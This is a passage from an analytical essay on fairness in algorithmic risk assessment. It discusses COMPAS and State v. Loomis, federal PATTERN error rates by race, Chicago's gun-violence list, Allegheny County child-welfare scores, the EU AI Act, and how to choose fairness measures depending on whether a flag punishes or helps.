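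Liu and colleagues recommend that institutions draw a chart linking their resources to their activities, and their activities to their goals. A risk tool changes one activity, usually the choice of whom to act on. The chart may show that spending money on more places in a programme would bring the institution closer to its goal than spending it on choosing better among the applicants.

### *State v. Loomis*

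A court can use a risk score for a decision that the score's developer did not have in mind, as happened with COMPAS. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report that the judge received before sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of supervision.

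On appeal, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place and manage people and plan their treatment. It called the tool "a poor fit" for setting the length or severity of a sentence, because sentences also serve to punish and deter, and a forecast of reoffending has no bearing on what someone deserves. But the justices unanimously upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS within limits:

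- Judges may use the scores to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of supervision.
- They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely.
- Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
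- Reports that contain the scores must carry written warnings. One is that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing. Another is that the scores identify high-risk groups, and not particular high-risk individuals.

These rules are hard to follow all at once. Suppose a judge is inclined to imprison two people for the same offence, but sends the one with a low score to a programme in the community and the one with a high score to prison. The judge has used the score for diversion, which is allowed, but has also used it to decide who goes to prison, which is not. The court could reply that the offence justified prison for both, so the score only made the judge more lenient to one of them. That is true if the judge settles on prison before seeing the scores, but nobody can check this when the scores arrive with the rest of the report. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said that the sentence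 would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, thought that the court did not understand the tool well enough and had been wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe.

The developer's aim matters only indirectly to the fairness of a sentence. If Northpointe had always sold the same formula for sentencing, Loomis would have had the same scores and the same sentence, and it is hard to see how the sentence would have been any fairer. The aim matters because developers tend to test a tool for the use they have in mind, and at the time nobody had finished validating COMPAS on people in Wisconsin. It also matters because people may rely on what they are told about a tool. COMPAS draws partly on an interview, and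 someone who admits to a drug problem in order to get treatment has not agreed to let a judge use the answer against them. Using it that way would be a concern even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

A vendor can also change its account of a tool's intended use without changing the formula. Northpointe later became equivant, whose *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* reports the ruling under the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though it also quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limits.

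### PATTERN and two uses in one law

Congress gave PATTERN, the federal prison tool, two uses from the start, whereas COMPAS gained its second use later. The Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN alongside a separate assessment of needs to place people in programmes meant to reduce reoffending. It also uses PATTERN to decide how quickly people earn time off. According to the National Institute of Justice, an eligible person earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days in a programme. People at minimum or low risk earn 15 days if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments, so 360 days in programmes can earn them 180 days of credit rather than 120. Under the First Step Act, higher-risk people also generally need a warden's approval before they can use their credits to leave prison early. A high score is therefore a reason both to give someone more help and to keep them in prison longer.

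The institute published the latest official revalidation in August 2024. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prisons in the year to September 2019. The table gives its results for men, counting a medium or high risk category as a flag. The outcome is any new arrest, apart from minor traffic offences, or a return to federal custody within three years.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
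|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19% | 37% | 72% |
| Black men | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| Hispanic men | 23% | 39% | 66% |
| Native American men | 41% | 25% | 83% |
| Asian men | 12% | 37% | 67% |

Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN flagged Black men more than twice as often as white men. If prisons use the flag to assign courses, the men it wrongly flagged get a course they may not have needed, but if prisons use it to decide how fast men earn credits, those same men lose five days of credit for every 30 days they spend in a programme.

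Different base rates would produce some of this gap in any tool, but PATTERN also overpredicts risk for some groups. At the same score on the general scale, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have the predicted outcome, and Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. On the scale for violent reoffending, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for violence. Someone must be in the lower-risk group on both scales to earn the extra credits. Some Black men therefore miss out on credits because the general scale overstates their risk, and others gain credits because the violence scale understates it. The institute did not publish error rates for the two scales combined.

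None of these people could have earned the credits, because the rules took effect in January 2020. The figures measure how well PATTERN would have sorted them, not what the Bureau does with its scores. The best evidence on how the Bureau uses the scores comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026) found that the Bureau lacks accurate data on who takes part in the programmes. GAO also reported that about 75% of the 57,902 people who entered the Bureau's prisons between June 2022 and March 2024 had their first risk assessment on time. A second audit, GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits of Moving Individuals* (2026), examined 29,934 people who could use their credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement. For 21,190 of them, or 71%, the Bureau had not applied all the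 time they had earned. A study of PATTERN's error rates would not detect this, though some people may lose more days to it than to a wrong score.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013, the Chicago police began piloting the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom a model rated at the highest risk of gun violence. The city presented the list as a way to reach people before they were shot or shot someone else. Officers could visit people on the list, sometimes with a social worker, to warn them and offer them services.

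Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers also found that police commanders had received little practical direction on what to do with the names, and suggested that some officers may have used the list to find leads in unsolved shootings. The study was not a randomised trial, so people on the list may have been more involved in shootings than the comparison group in ways that the records did not show.

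The stated aim was protective, but a commander who receives a list of names and no staff or money for services can still order patrols, stops and arrests. The actions available to commanders were a better guide to how they might use the list than the city's announcements were. The department stopped using the model in November 2019.

Officials can also change a tool's use by changing the data they enter. Mulligan and colleagues cite the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found that some probation officers altered their entries until the tool gave the score they thought a defendant deserved. An error rate calculated from those scores would measure the officers' judgment as well as the formula.

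### Two child-welfare scores in one county

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has two tools that predict nearly the same outcome. Since 2016, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses county records to estimate the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years, and the staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate the family. In 2020 the county started Hello Baby, which uses a similar model to estimate the chance that it will remove a newborn from home before age three. The county offers the families with the highest scores intensive support, which they can decline.

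An investigator may visit a family that the screening tool wrongly flags, while a family that Hello Baby wrongly flags gets an offer of help. Parents would therefore have good reason to object more strongly to the screening tool, even if the two tools had identical error rates.

Even a tool meant to offer support can lead to an investigation. Pennsylvania law requires many people who work with children to report suspected abuse. A support worker who visits a family because of its Hello Baby score may see something they have to report, and the report could lead to an investigation. The county has said that it does not use Hello Baby scores in investigations, but that promise does not cover what a visitor sees in the home. Judging whether an intervention is supportive therefore requires looking at what happens after the first offer.

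### Which senses of purpose bear on fairness

In all these cases, how much a flag harms or helps a person depends on what officials can do in response and what they actually do. These are therefore the best guides to how serious each kind of error is. A tool's stated aim is a poor guide, since the Strategic Subject List was meant to protect people but may have led to arrests. The predicted outcome is also a poor guide, since the two Allegheny County tools predict almost the same outcome but can lead to very different visits.

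The intended use still matters because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before a tool goes into service, when there is no actual use to examine. It also provides a standard for judging whether people have misused the tool. If only actual use counted, Chicago officers who treated the list as a source of leads would simply have given it a new purpose, and there would be no basis for calling that misuse.

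A tool's stated purpose is worth relying on only if it is believable, and a good way to test that is to look at what officials can do with the score. An agency that says a score is for offering help should be able to point to the staff and budget for it. Officials can nearly always do something harmful with a score, so every tool would fail if all possible uses counted. A reviewer can instead ask which uses are likely, given the officials' powers, incentives and resources. European law includes a similar test.

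### How European law fixes purpose

The EU's AI Act defines the "intended purpose" of a system as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documents and sales materials all count as evidence, so a vendor cannot easily warn against a use in the manual while advertising it in a brochure. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Under such a rule, the supplier of a list like Chicago's would have had to consider what police commanders were likely to do with it.

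The Act classifies systems largely by use. Its high-risk list, Annex III, includes some tools that police use to assess the risk of offending and tools that authorities use to decide who gets public benefits and services, so tools used to support people can also count as high-risk. The Act bans some kinds of crime prediction. It applies only to AI systems, and a short points formula such as the PSA might not count as one.

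Under the EU AI Act, an institution that buys and uses a system is a "deployer" and must follow the provider's instructions. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers who repurpose a system for a high-risk use take on the provider's duties. That rule is clearest when the system was not high-risk before. If a prison moves an unchanged score from one high-risk use to another, the Act's wording leaves more room for argument, because it refers to a "substantial modification" of the system and the prison has not changed the software.

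Most of these duties are not yet in force. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes mostly gave the EU more time.

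Under the General Data Protection Regulation's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation has to consider how closely it is linked to the old one, the context in which the data were collected, how sensitive they are, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. If a clinic asked patients about their drug use to treat them and then passed the answers to a sentencing court, nearly all of these factors would count against compatibility. A separate, more permissive directive covers the police and criminal courts. It lets them reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises the reuse and it is necessary and proportionate.

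Purpose limitation rules can stop an institution from quietly changing what a score is for, but they don't make the permitted uses fair. Congress wrote into one statute that the Bureau would use the same PATTERN risk category to offer help and to withhold time off, so such a rule would give little basis for objecting to either use.

### When one score serves two uses

An institution that wants to use an existing score for a new decision can reassess the tool, set a separate threshold, or leave the score out of that decision.

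A risk tool needs a new assessment whenever it is used for a decision that involves different people, a different outcome or a different period. A COMPAS score from the day of sentencing may be a reasonable guide to what someone would do on probation that year. It is a worse guide to what they would do after six years in prison, when they will be older and prison may have changed them. If the assessment shows that the tool predicts poorly for the new decision, changing the threshold will not fix the problem.

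If the score is accurate enough for both decisions, the institution can set a different threshold for each. Among men in the 2019 PATTERN cohort, 31% of those at low risk on the general scale had the outcome within three years, compared with 59% at medium risk and 78% at high risk. The threshold for the extra credits falls between low and medium risk, so it excludes the medium-risk men, 41% of whom did not have the outcome. The government could withhold the extra credits only from men at high risk, and give priority for scarce programme places to everyone at medium risk or above. At present, each person has one category for both purposes. The attorney general moved the thresholds between categories in 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact but affected every use of the categories at once.

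Separate thresholds do not help when the second use undermines the first. Parents might refuse Hello Baby if a high score could count against them in an investigation, and a prisoner might hide a drug problem if admitting it meant being released later. In such cases, the institution should bar the second use, which requires controlling who sees the score. The judge in Loomis's case had a written warning against misusing the scores but could still see them in the same report.

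Barring a second use of a risk score can harm defendants, since a low score might have persuaded a judge to keep someone out of prison. Courts could try to avoid this harm by allowing a second use only when it makes the decision more lenient, as Wisconsin's rule on diversion seems to do. But if a diversion programme has ten places and the ten people with the lowest scores get them, the eleventh goes to prison because of a score. It is safer to bar any new use until someone has assessed it, and to bar it permanently where people gave the information in exchange for help.

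## Which errors matter when a flag brings punishment or help

If the seriousness of an error depends on what officials do with a score, the obvious way to choose a measure of fairness is to ask whether a flag will hurt or help the person. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a free toolkit, built at the University of Chicago, that calculates error rates for each group and reports how far they differ. Data scientists and policymakers who tried it before its release complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on which one fitted their problem. The researchers responded with the "fairness tree", a diagram that leads users to a measure based on the type of intervention, including whether it hurts or helps people.

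### The fairness tree

In the tree, the choice of error rate depends on whom a mistake harms. If a flag leads to detention, a person who is wrongly flagged is jailed without good reason, while a person who is wrongly passed over avoids detention and has no complaint of their own. Auditors should therefore compare false positive rates or false discovery rates across groups. If a flag leads to housing help, a wrongly flagged person gets help they did not need, which does them little harm. The person with a complaint is the one who needed help and did not get it, so auditors should compare false negative rates or false omission rates.

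Saleiro and colleagues also tell users to concentrate on wrong flags when an intervention is very expensive. This is a different kind of reason, because a city that pays for an intervention someone did not need has wasted money but has not wronged that person.

In the invented example of Groups A and B, where the tool flags 450 people in one group and 150 in the other, the tree gives only a partial answer. If the flag leads to detention, Group A fares much worse on false positive rate (30% against 6.25%), but the two groups have equal false discovery rates. The tree would not have settled the COMPAS dispute either, because ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's are both on the branch for flags that hurt the people flagged.

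If the flag leads to support, which group is worse off depends on which of the two recommended measures is used. Group B is worse off by false negative rate, because the programme misses 50% of the Group B members who will be rearrested, against 40% in Group A. Group A is worse off by false omission rate, because 36% of the Group A members left out of the programme will be rearrested, against 12% in Group B.

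The measures also require opposite remedies. Suppose the programme has 600 places, one for each person the tool flags. Equalizing false negative rates would mean moving places from Group A to Group B, while equalizing false omission rates would mean moving them the other way. Even if Group A got all 600 places, and two-thirds of them still went to people who would be rearrested, 25% of the people left out in Group A (100 of 400) would be rearrested, compared with 20% in Group B, which would have no places.

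Knowing a flag's purpose therefore narrows the choice from four measures to two. The choice between those two depends partly on how many people the programme can take.

### A programme with 150 places

Saleiro and colleagues used the toolkit to audit a model for a large, unnamed US city that wanted to offer preventive help to people who repeatedly pass through its courts and jails. The model ranked roughly 400,000 such people by their risk of returning within six months, and the city could help 150 of them. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 73% returned. The city's existing rule ranked people by how often they had recently been in the system, and 43% of those it selected returned. If the city had chosen people at random, the figure would have been 4.4%.

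Because the intervention was meant to help, the auditors looked at the people the model missed. They judged false negative rates unsuitable for a programme with so few places, so they compared false omission rates, which were 5.6% for Black people, 4.4% for Hispanic people and 3.5% for white people. The auditors counted these gaps as bias but found the city's existing rule more biased.

They were right to reject false negative parity, at least in the form Aequitas uses. Nearly 18,000 of the 400,000 people would return, so a programme that helps 150 people must miss more than 99% of those who would. Aequitas divides one group's rate by another's, and a common setting treats any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. When every group's false negative rate is close to 100%, the ratios are close to 1, so almost any way of sharing out the places will pass.

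But false omission rates have the opposite problem. Removing 150 people hardly changes the hundreds of thousands who remain, so each group's omission rate is almost the same as its base rate. The audit's figures imply that the data included about 90,000 Black people. Giving all 150 places to Black people would have lowered their omission rate by less than 0.2 percentage points and left its ratio to the white rate far above 1.25. No choice of 150 people could have passed this test, so it can't be used to judge the model.

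Two of the same researchers later came to this view. In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) describe a Los Angeles programme that is probably the one in the audit, since the numbers match closely. They point out that omission rates in such a small programme nearly equal the base rates and cannot be balanced, and they chose equal recall instead.

### Equal recall in Los Angeles

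The recidivism reduction unit of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which handles misdemeanour cases, wanted to offer people social services instead of ordinary sentences, but the time between an arrest and the decision on the case was too short to work out a plan. The unit therefore intended to prepare 150 plans in advance and use each one only if the person came back with a new case. A model selected the candidates from 415,614 people who had more than one earlier case or jail booking. In the first half of 2017, 109 of its 150 choices had a new case or booking. The figure was 104 for the second half of the year, whose records the researchers received only after making their predictions.

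This design fits the tree's assumptions unusually well. If the person does not return, the unit wastes some staff time and nothing happens to the person. Only people who return and have no plan waiting for them lose out.

Recall is the share of people who will return whom the programme reaches. Equal recall means that a person who will return has the same chance of having a plan whatever their group. This is mathematically the same as equal false negative rates, but a ratio test can give very different results for the two measures when recall is very low or very high. The highest recall in any group was 0.81%, and recall for white people was 0.66%, a ratio of about 1.2. The corresponding false negative rates are 99.19% and 99.34%, and their ratio is almost exactly 1. The difference is 0.15 percentage points in both cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)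 warns that the seemingly innocent choice between a difference and a ratio can affect how much unfairness an audit finds.

The unadjusted list had similar recall for Black and white people, but included considerably too few Hispanic people. To correct this, Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group. They ranked each group's members by score and calculated what share of the group's returning members the list would include at each point in the ranking. They then moved down all the rankings together, keeping those shares equal, until they had 150 names. They chose the thresholds using past data, because nobody knows in advance who will return.

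Precision fell from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct choices to 106. To avoid taking places away from anyone, the office could keep the original 150 people and add others from the groups with lower recall. That would require 218 places.

The researchers also offered the office a version in which groups with higher base rates have higher recall. With 228 places, recall would be 1.04% for Black people, 0.80% for Hispanic people and 0.66% for white people. If the plans work equally well for everyone, equal recall would help each group in proportion to its need and leave the existing gaps between groups, whereas this version was meant to narrow them. It addresses the concern behind false omission rates, that some groups have more unmet need, with a standard that a small programme can meet.

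Separate thresholds mean that two people with the same score may be treated differently because of their race. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that any move from efficiency towards equality has this effect. If the office had picked a less accurate model with more equal results, somebody would also have lost a place that the more accurate model would have given them, but nobody would have noticed. American law is unsettled here. Some scholars think *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about promotions in a fire department, may rule out adjusting results by race after the fact. Others answer that the wrong in *Ricci* was taking back a benefit already awarded, which an office does not do when it changes a tool for future decisions.

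With so few places, auditors also have to consider chance. White people got 10% of the 150 places in the Aequitas audit, so their recall depended on at most 15 correct choices, and one more or one fewer would have changed it noticeably. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) criticizes fairness toolkits for reporting gaps and supplying methods to close them without establishing whether the evidence for a gap is strong enough to justify acting on it.

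### Whether equal recall is cheap elsewhere

The small loss of precision in Los Angeles could have been luck. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, therefore repeated the exercise in four other settings:

- In Johnson County, Kansas, the model chose 500 people with a history of mental health needs for outreach, based on their risk of going back to jail.
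- In San Jose, California, it chose which apartment buildings to inspect for serious safety violations.
- In El Salvador, it chose 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school.
- On DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers raise money for classroom projects, it chose 1,000 requests at risk of failing. This was an exercise with public data, and the other three were projects with government agencies.

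The unadjusted models had large gaps in recall between groups. In Kansas, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others. In El Salvador, the gap between students of normal age for their grade and older students was as large as 250%. Group thresholds greatly reduced these gaps when the researchers applied them to later data, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point.

The researchers suggest that scarcity may explain this. When a programme takes only the people with the highest scores, those just below the line are nearly as likely to have the outcome as those just above it, so swapping some of them makes the selection only slightly less accurate. A larger programme reaches further down the list, where it may have to take many people to find a few more in need.

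Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) only partly agree in *Resource-constrained Fairness*. They varied the number of places from 1% to 100% of the people in six public datasets. On average, requiring equal recall reduced precision by at most 1.4 percentage points, while selecting equal shares of each group reduced it by up to 6.9 points. But in four of the datasets, the loss was largest when places were scarcest. They found that equality barely reduces precision in very small programmes only if the base rate is much higher than the share of people selected and the model predicts well. Los Angeles easily met the first condition, since 4.4% of people returned and the programme had places for fewer than 0.04%. El Salvador probably did too, with places for about 3% of students and dropout rates of 15% or more. An agency with places for 5% of people and a base rate of 5% would not meet the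 first condition, so it might lose more precision.

Goethals and colleagues also show why a fixed number of places strengthens the case for equality. Critics of parity rules object to "levelling down", which means making one group worse off without making anyone better off. For example, a hospital could equalize recall in cancer screening by missing more cancers in the group it serves best. But if the hospital has a fixed number of appointments and uses them all, an appointment taken from one group goes to another. If it wants to raise the lowest group's recall as far as possible, it will keep moving appointments from groups with higher recall until recall is equal. This assumes that extra appointments raise recall in the worse-off group, which may not happen if the model predicts badly for its members.

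More recent work is less encouraging about adjustments of this kind. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines the early warning systems that colleges buy to find students who may not finish their programmes. Colleges usually cannot see or change the vendor's model, so they can only adjust its results. McConvey and colleagues built a model on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario and tried six ways of adjusting its results to meet different standards of fairness. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two favoured groups that were already doing well, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

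These results are compatible with the findings from Los Angeles and the four later settings, because McConvey and colleagues tested methods with several aims, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted only recall, the measure they had chosen to suit their programmes. But an agency that buys a general fairness adjustment may not get the results that a method designed around its own programme would give. The Ontario study also used a simulated version of the college's system, so its error rates may not match the real system's.

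### When the error harms somebody else

The person who gains or loses is often someone other than the person with the score, which the tree does not account for. Saleiro and colleagues also audited a model that predicted which police officers would have an "adverse event" with the public in the next year, ranging from discourtesy to an unjustified shooting. The department had the resources to give extra training or counselling to 10% of its officers. The model found 10–15% more of the high-risk officers than the department's existing system and had a 40% lower false positive rate. The department began using it in November 2017.

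The auditors compared both false discovery rates and false omission rates, although training and counselling sound like help. The model's false discovery rates were unfair to divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, Black officers. Its false omission rates were slightly unfair to female, divorced and Black officers.

Saleiro and colleagues do not explain why both errors count, but one good reason is that they can harm different people. A wrong flag may damage an officer's reputation or career. When the model misses an officer who goes on to hurt someone, the main victim is a member of the public. Comparing omission rates between male and female officers cannot show whether that harm falls equally on different groups of the public. To find out, the department would need to know which neighbourhoods the missed officers patrolled and whom they hurt.

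Housing inspections raise the same problem, because an inspection is a burden on the landlord and a benefit to the tenants. Saleiro and colleagues give inspections as an example of a punitive intervention, because an owner may have to pay fines and repair costs. In the later study of San Jose, Rodolfa and colleagues treat them as a benefit, because they protect the people living in the buildings. Rayid Ghani and Kit Rodolfa co-wrote both papers, so the difference is not a dispute between separate research groups. An audit on behalf of landlords should compare wrong flags, and one on behalf of tenants should compare the dangerous buildings that inspectors miss in richer and poorer neighbourhoods, as the San Jose study did.

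### Interventions that help and burden the same person

An intervention may both help and punish, even when it affects only one person. Compulsory drug treatment is meant to help, but it takes away the person's freedom to refuse. A wrong flag therefore does real harm, and so does a missed case if the treatment works. A mistaken offer of treatment does limited harm if the person can decline it without penalty, but a defendant who declines a court's offer usually goes back to facing the ordinary sentence.

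Electronic monitoring may be a benefit or a burden, depending on what would have happened without it. Suppose a court fits 100 people with ankle monitors. Without the monitors, 60 of them would have been in jail and 40 would have gone home. The programme helps the 60 people for whom it is an alternative to jail and burdens the other 40.

False positives are also the errors to look for with the 60, even if monitoring is treated as help. The tree looks for false negatives in cases of help because it assumes that help goes to people with high scores, but a court that offers monitoring instead of jail gives it to people whose scores are not too high. A defendant who would have caused no trouble suffers from a false positive if a high score leads the court to jail him, or to monitor him instead of sending him home. The court should therefore compare false positive rates at both thresholds, between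 release and monitoring and between monitoring and jail. The same applies to extra time off for low-risk federal prisoners, because those who lose it by mistake are people whose risk PATTERN overestimated.

A more reliable version of the rule is to identify which side of the threshold is worse for the person and count the people the tool wrongly puts there. This also avoids confusion over what "positive" means. In the Ontario study, a "positive" prediction means that the student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. Someone who remembered only that false negatives matter when a flag brings help would instead count successful students who took up an adviser's time.

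Home visits like those in Allegheny County are harder to classify as punishment or help, because the harm from a wrong flag depends partly on whether the visitor reports suspected abuse. Suppose that visitors report 2% of wrongly flagged families in one group and 6% in another, where they more often mistake poor housing for neglect. Even if the false positive rates were equal, a wrong flag would be three times as likely to lead to a report in the second group. An audit of the scores alone would not detect this difference.

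Help can also carry a stigma. McConvey and colleagues draw on their fieldwork to imagine a student who is the first in her family to attend college and is coping well. The system flags her largely because of her postcode, funding and family background, and she takes the adviser's message as a judgment that she does not belong. *Context matters*, a guide for people who use predictions to improve services, warns that extra services can burden or stigmatize the people chosen for them.

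The design of a programme can reduce this harm. In Los Angeles, nobody contacts people to say that a model has flagged them. The office would also ideally prepare a plan for everyone, so receiving one singles a person out less than a special programme for high-risk people would. Rodolfa and colleagues still wanted the office to watch for stigma.

Some proposals for regulation depend on distinguishing help from punishment. In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, Park (2023) proposes that regulators require fairness and explainability from "allocative" systems, which share out scarce goods, and accuracy and explainability from "punitive" ones, which impose sanctions. Park reasons that people competing for a scarce place must be compared with each other, whereas a sanction can depend on the facts about one person. But a defendant has at least as much reason to care about unequal errors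 as an applicant for a training course, and a tool can be accurate overall even if most of the people it wrongly flags belong to one group. A regulator would also have to decide whether a housing inspection is a sanction before knowing which standard to apply.

### Who decides that it is help

Institutions have a reason to describe what they do as help, because the tree then directs attention away from the people they wrongly flag. Chicago presented its list of people at risk of gun violence as protective. An auditor who accepted that description would have checked whether the list missed future victims equally often in each group, but would not have counted the people police pursued because they were listed by mistake. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own work. They assumed that the Los Angeles plans would benefit people after talking to the City Attorney's Office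 and reading earlier research, and they say the office should test that assumption regularly.

An institution could ask the people affected whether, for example, parents want the visits or defendants would choose monitoring over the alternative. Their answers are good evidence of whether an intervention is a burden, but may not be enough to choose a single measure of fairness. In *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers asked stakeholders to choose measures for different personal characteristics. Of the 26 participants who concentrated on outcomes, only six used the same measure, or combination of measures, throughout. The institution would still have to decide whose view should prevail, and its wording of the questions could influence the answers.

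Another reply is to measure what the intervention does. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports growing criticism that the usual fairness measures compare rates of decisions rather than their effects. *Learning to be Fair* gives the example of a programme that drives people to court, where a missed date can lead to jail. The organizers could estimate how much a ride improves each person's chance of appearing, which would show whom the rides help. Such estimates would reveal when a support programme does nothing, but they cover only recorded outcomes. A trial of home visits might find fewer injuries to children and still miss the fear that the visits caused.

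The remaining reply is to weight each error by the harm it does, instead of classing interventions as help or punishment. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) recommends choosing a measure by asking which error harms the affected people most. In medical diagnosis that may be a missed illness, though the answer depends on the illness and on how well doctors limit the harm from false alarms. For a home visit, an agency might decide that missing a family in need is four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. It could then add up both kinds of harm without calling the visit help or punishment. Critics could see the agency's ratio and argue for a different one.

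Agreeing on how bad each mistake is does not remove the disagreement between the measures, however. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) explains how the familiar rates result from giving a value to each of the four combinations of prediction and outcome, then averaging over all or part of a group. In the support programme for Groups A and B, suppose each missed person counts as a harm of 1 and everyone else as 0. Averaged over the people who will be rearrested, the harm is 0.40 in Group A and 0.50 in Group B, which are the false negative rates. Averaged over the people left out of the programme, it is 0.36 and 0.12, which are the false omission rates. Averaged over everyone, it is 0.20 and 0.10. The agency must still decide whether Group B has the stronger claim, because its members in need are more likely to miss out, or Group A, because a larger share of all its members go without help they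 need.

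## Whether purpose changes the fairness of the prediction or only of the decision

The fairness tree treats a wrong flag as something an institution does to a person. But a flag results from both an estimate of what the person will do and a rule for acting on that estimate. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the estimate can be fair or unfair by itself.

On the two-stage view, every prediction should meet the same standard, freedom from bias, and purpose matters only when an institution distributes benefits and burdens. On the whole-system view, a prediction is neither fair nor unfair until somebody uses it. Suppose a county calculates risk scores that overstate risk for one ethnic group but does not use them. Both sides agree that the scores are wrong. They are also unfair on the two-stage view, but on the whole-system view the county has not yet been unfair to anyone.

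If predictions have a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on their use, an engineer can certify a tool as fair, and courts, hospitals and housing offices can all rely on the certificate. Otherwise, every new use needs a new judgment about fairness, even when nobody doubts the tool's accuracy.

### Beigang's two stages

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, describes a decision system as a pair. A predictive model aims at accuracy, and a decision function aims at whatever the institution values. In an invented example, a bank estimates an applicant's chance of default from income in thousands of dollars (x₁) and a repayment record (x₂) that runs from 0 for no late payments to 2 for many:

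chance of default = S(−0.05x₁ + 1.5x₂), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Alice earns $35,000 and has never paid late, so her chance of default is S(−1.75), or 14.8%. The decision function rejects anyone whose chance of default is 30% or more, so Alice gets the loan.

Accuracy is a standard for the 14.8% estimate but not for the decision about the loan. Beigang argues that predictions and decisions also have different moral standards. Predictive fairness requires estimates without systematic errors linked to a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Allocative fairness requires a just distribution of a good, or of a burden such as extra monitoring. For each good or burden, some properties must correlate with receiving it and others must not. If jobs should go to the talented and diligent, for example, talent and diligence must correlate with getting a job. Gender must not correlate with it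 if men and women should get jobs at equal rates.

A prediction can be biased even when the decision that follows is acceptable, and an accurate prediction can lead to an unfair policy. Suppose an employer believes that women cannot work hard, but hires a woman anyway because the other applicant has no qualifications. The outcome is acceptable despite the biased prediction. Another employer correctly predicts that the children of long-serving staff will be more productive, and prefers them. This policy violates equality of opportunity because it shuts out many non-Christian applicants, whose parents are recent immigrants.

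Unfair predictions and unfair decisions also need different remedies. In one of Beigang's examples, a model estimates the risk of crime only from where people live, giving 20% for one neighbourhood and 80% for another, and the police monitor anyone above 70%. Half of the white people and half of the non-white people go on to commit a crime. Among those who do not, the average score is 20% for white people and 50% for non-white people. Beigang counts this as predictive bias, and the remedy is a better model. In another example, a university uses a model to predict which applicants will succeed, and admits those applicants. The model works equally well for students with and without dyslexia, but the university admits one in four of those with dyslexia and two in four of those without. If dyslexia should not affect a person's chance of a place, the university has to change its admission rule,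 because more accurate predictions will not help.

Beigang uses the distinction to answer objections to particular measures. One objection concerns a lender that keeps error rates equal across groups of students. If a student turns down a loan they would have repaid, the lender might have to withdraw loans from students in other groups to make the rates equal again, which seems absurd. Beigang replies that equal error rates are a standard for predictions, and the predictions have not changed. This answers the objection, but it also means that equal error rates are no longer a test of whether the lender distributes loans fairly.

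A more serious problem is that Beigang's test of decisions ignores the threshold. The test assumes perfectly accurate predictions so that the model's mistakes don't count against the decision function. A perfect score is always 0% or 100%, so a bank that refuses loans at a 30% risk would turn away the same people as one that refuses them at 5%. Even the remedy that Beigang suggests for the university, a separate threshold for students with dyslexia, would fail the test. With perfect scores, a threshold of 70% for most students and 50% for those with dyslexia would admit the same people as before. Real scores fall in between, and the threshold largely determines how many people a court jails needlessly. Beigang could test the decision function on real scores instead, but the model's errors would then affect whether the decision counts as fair.

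### Fair predictions, just decisions and whole systems

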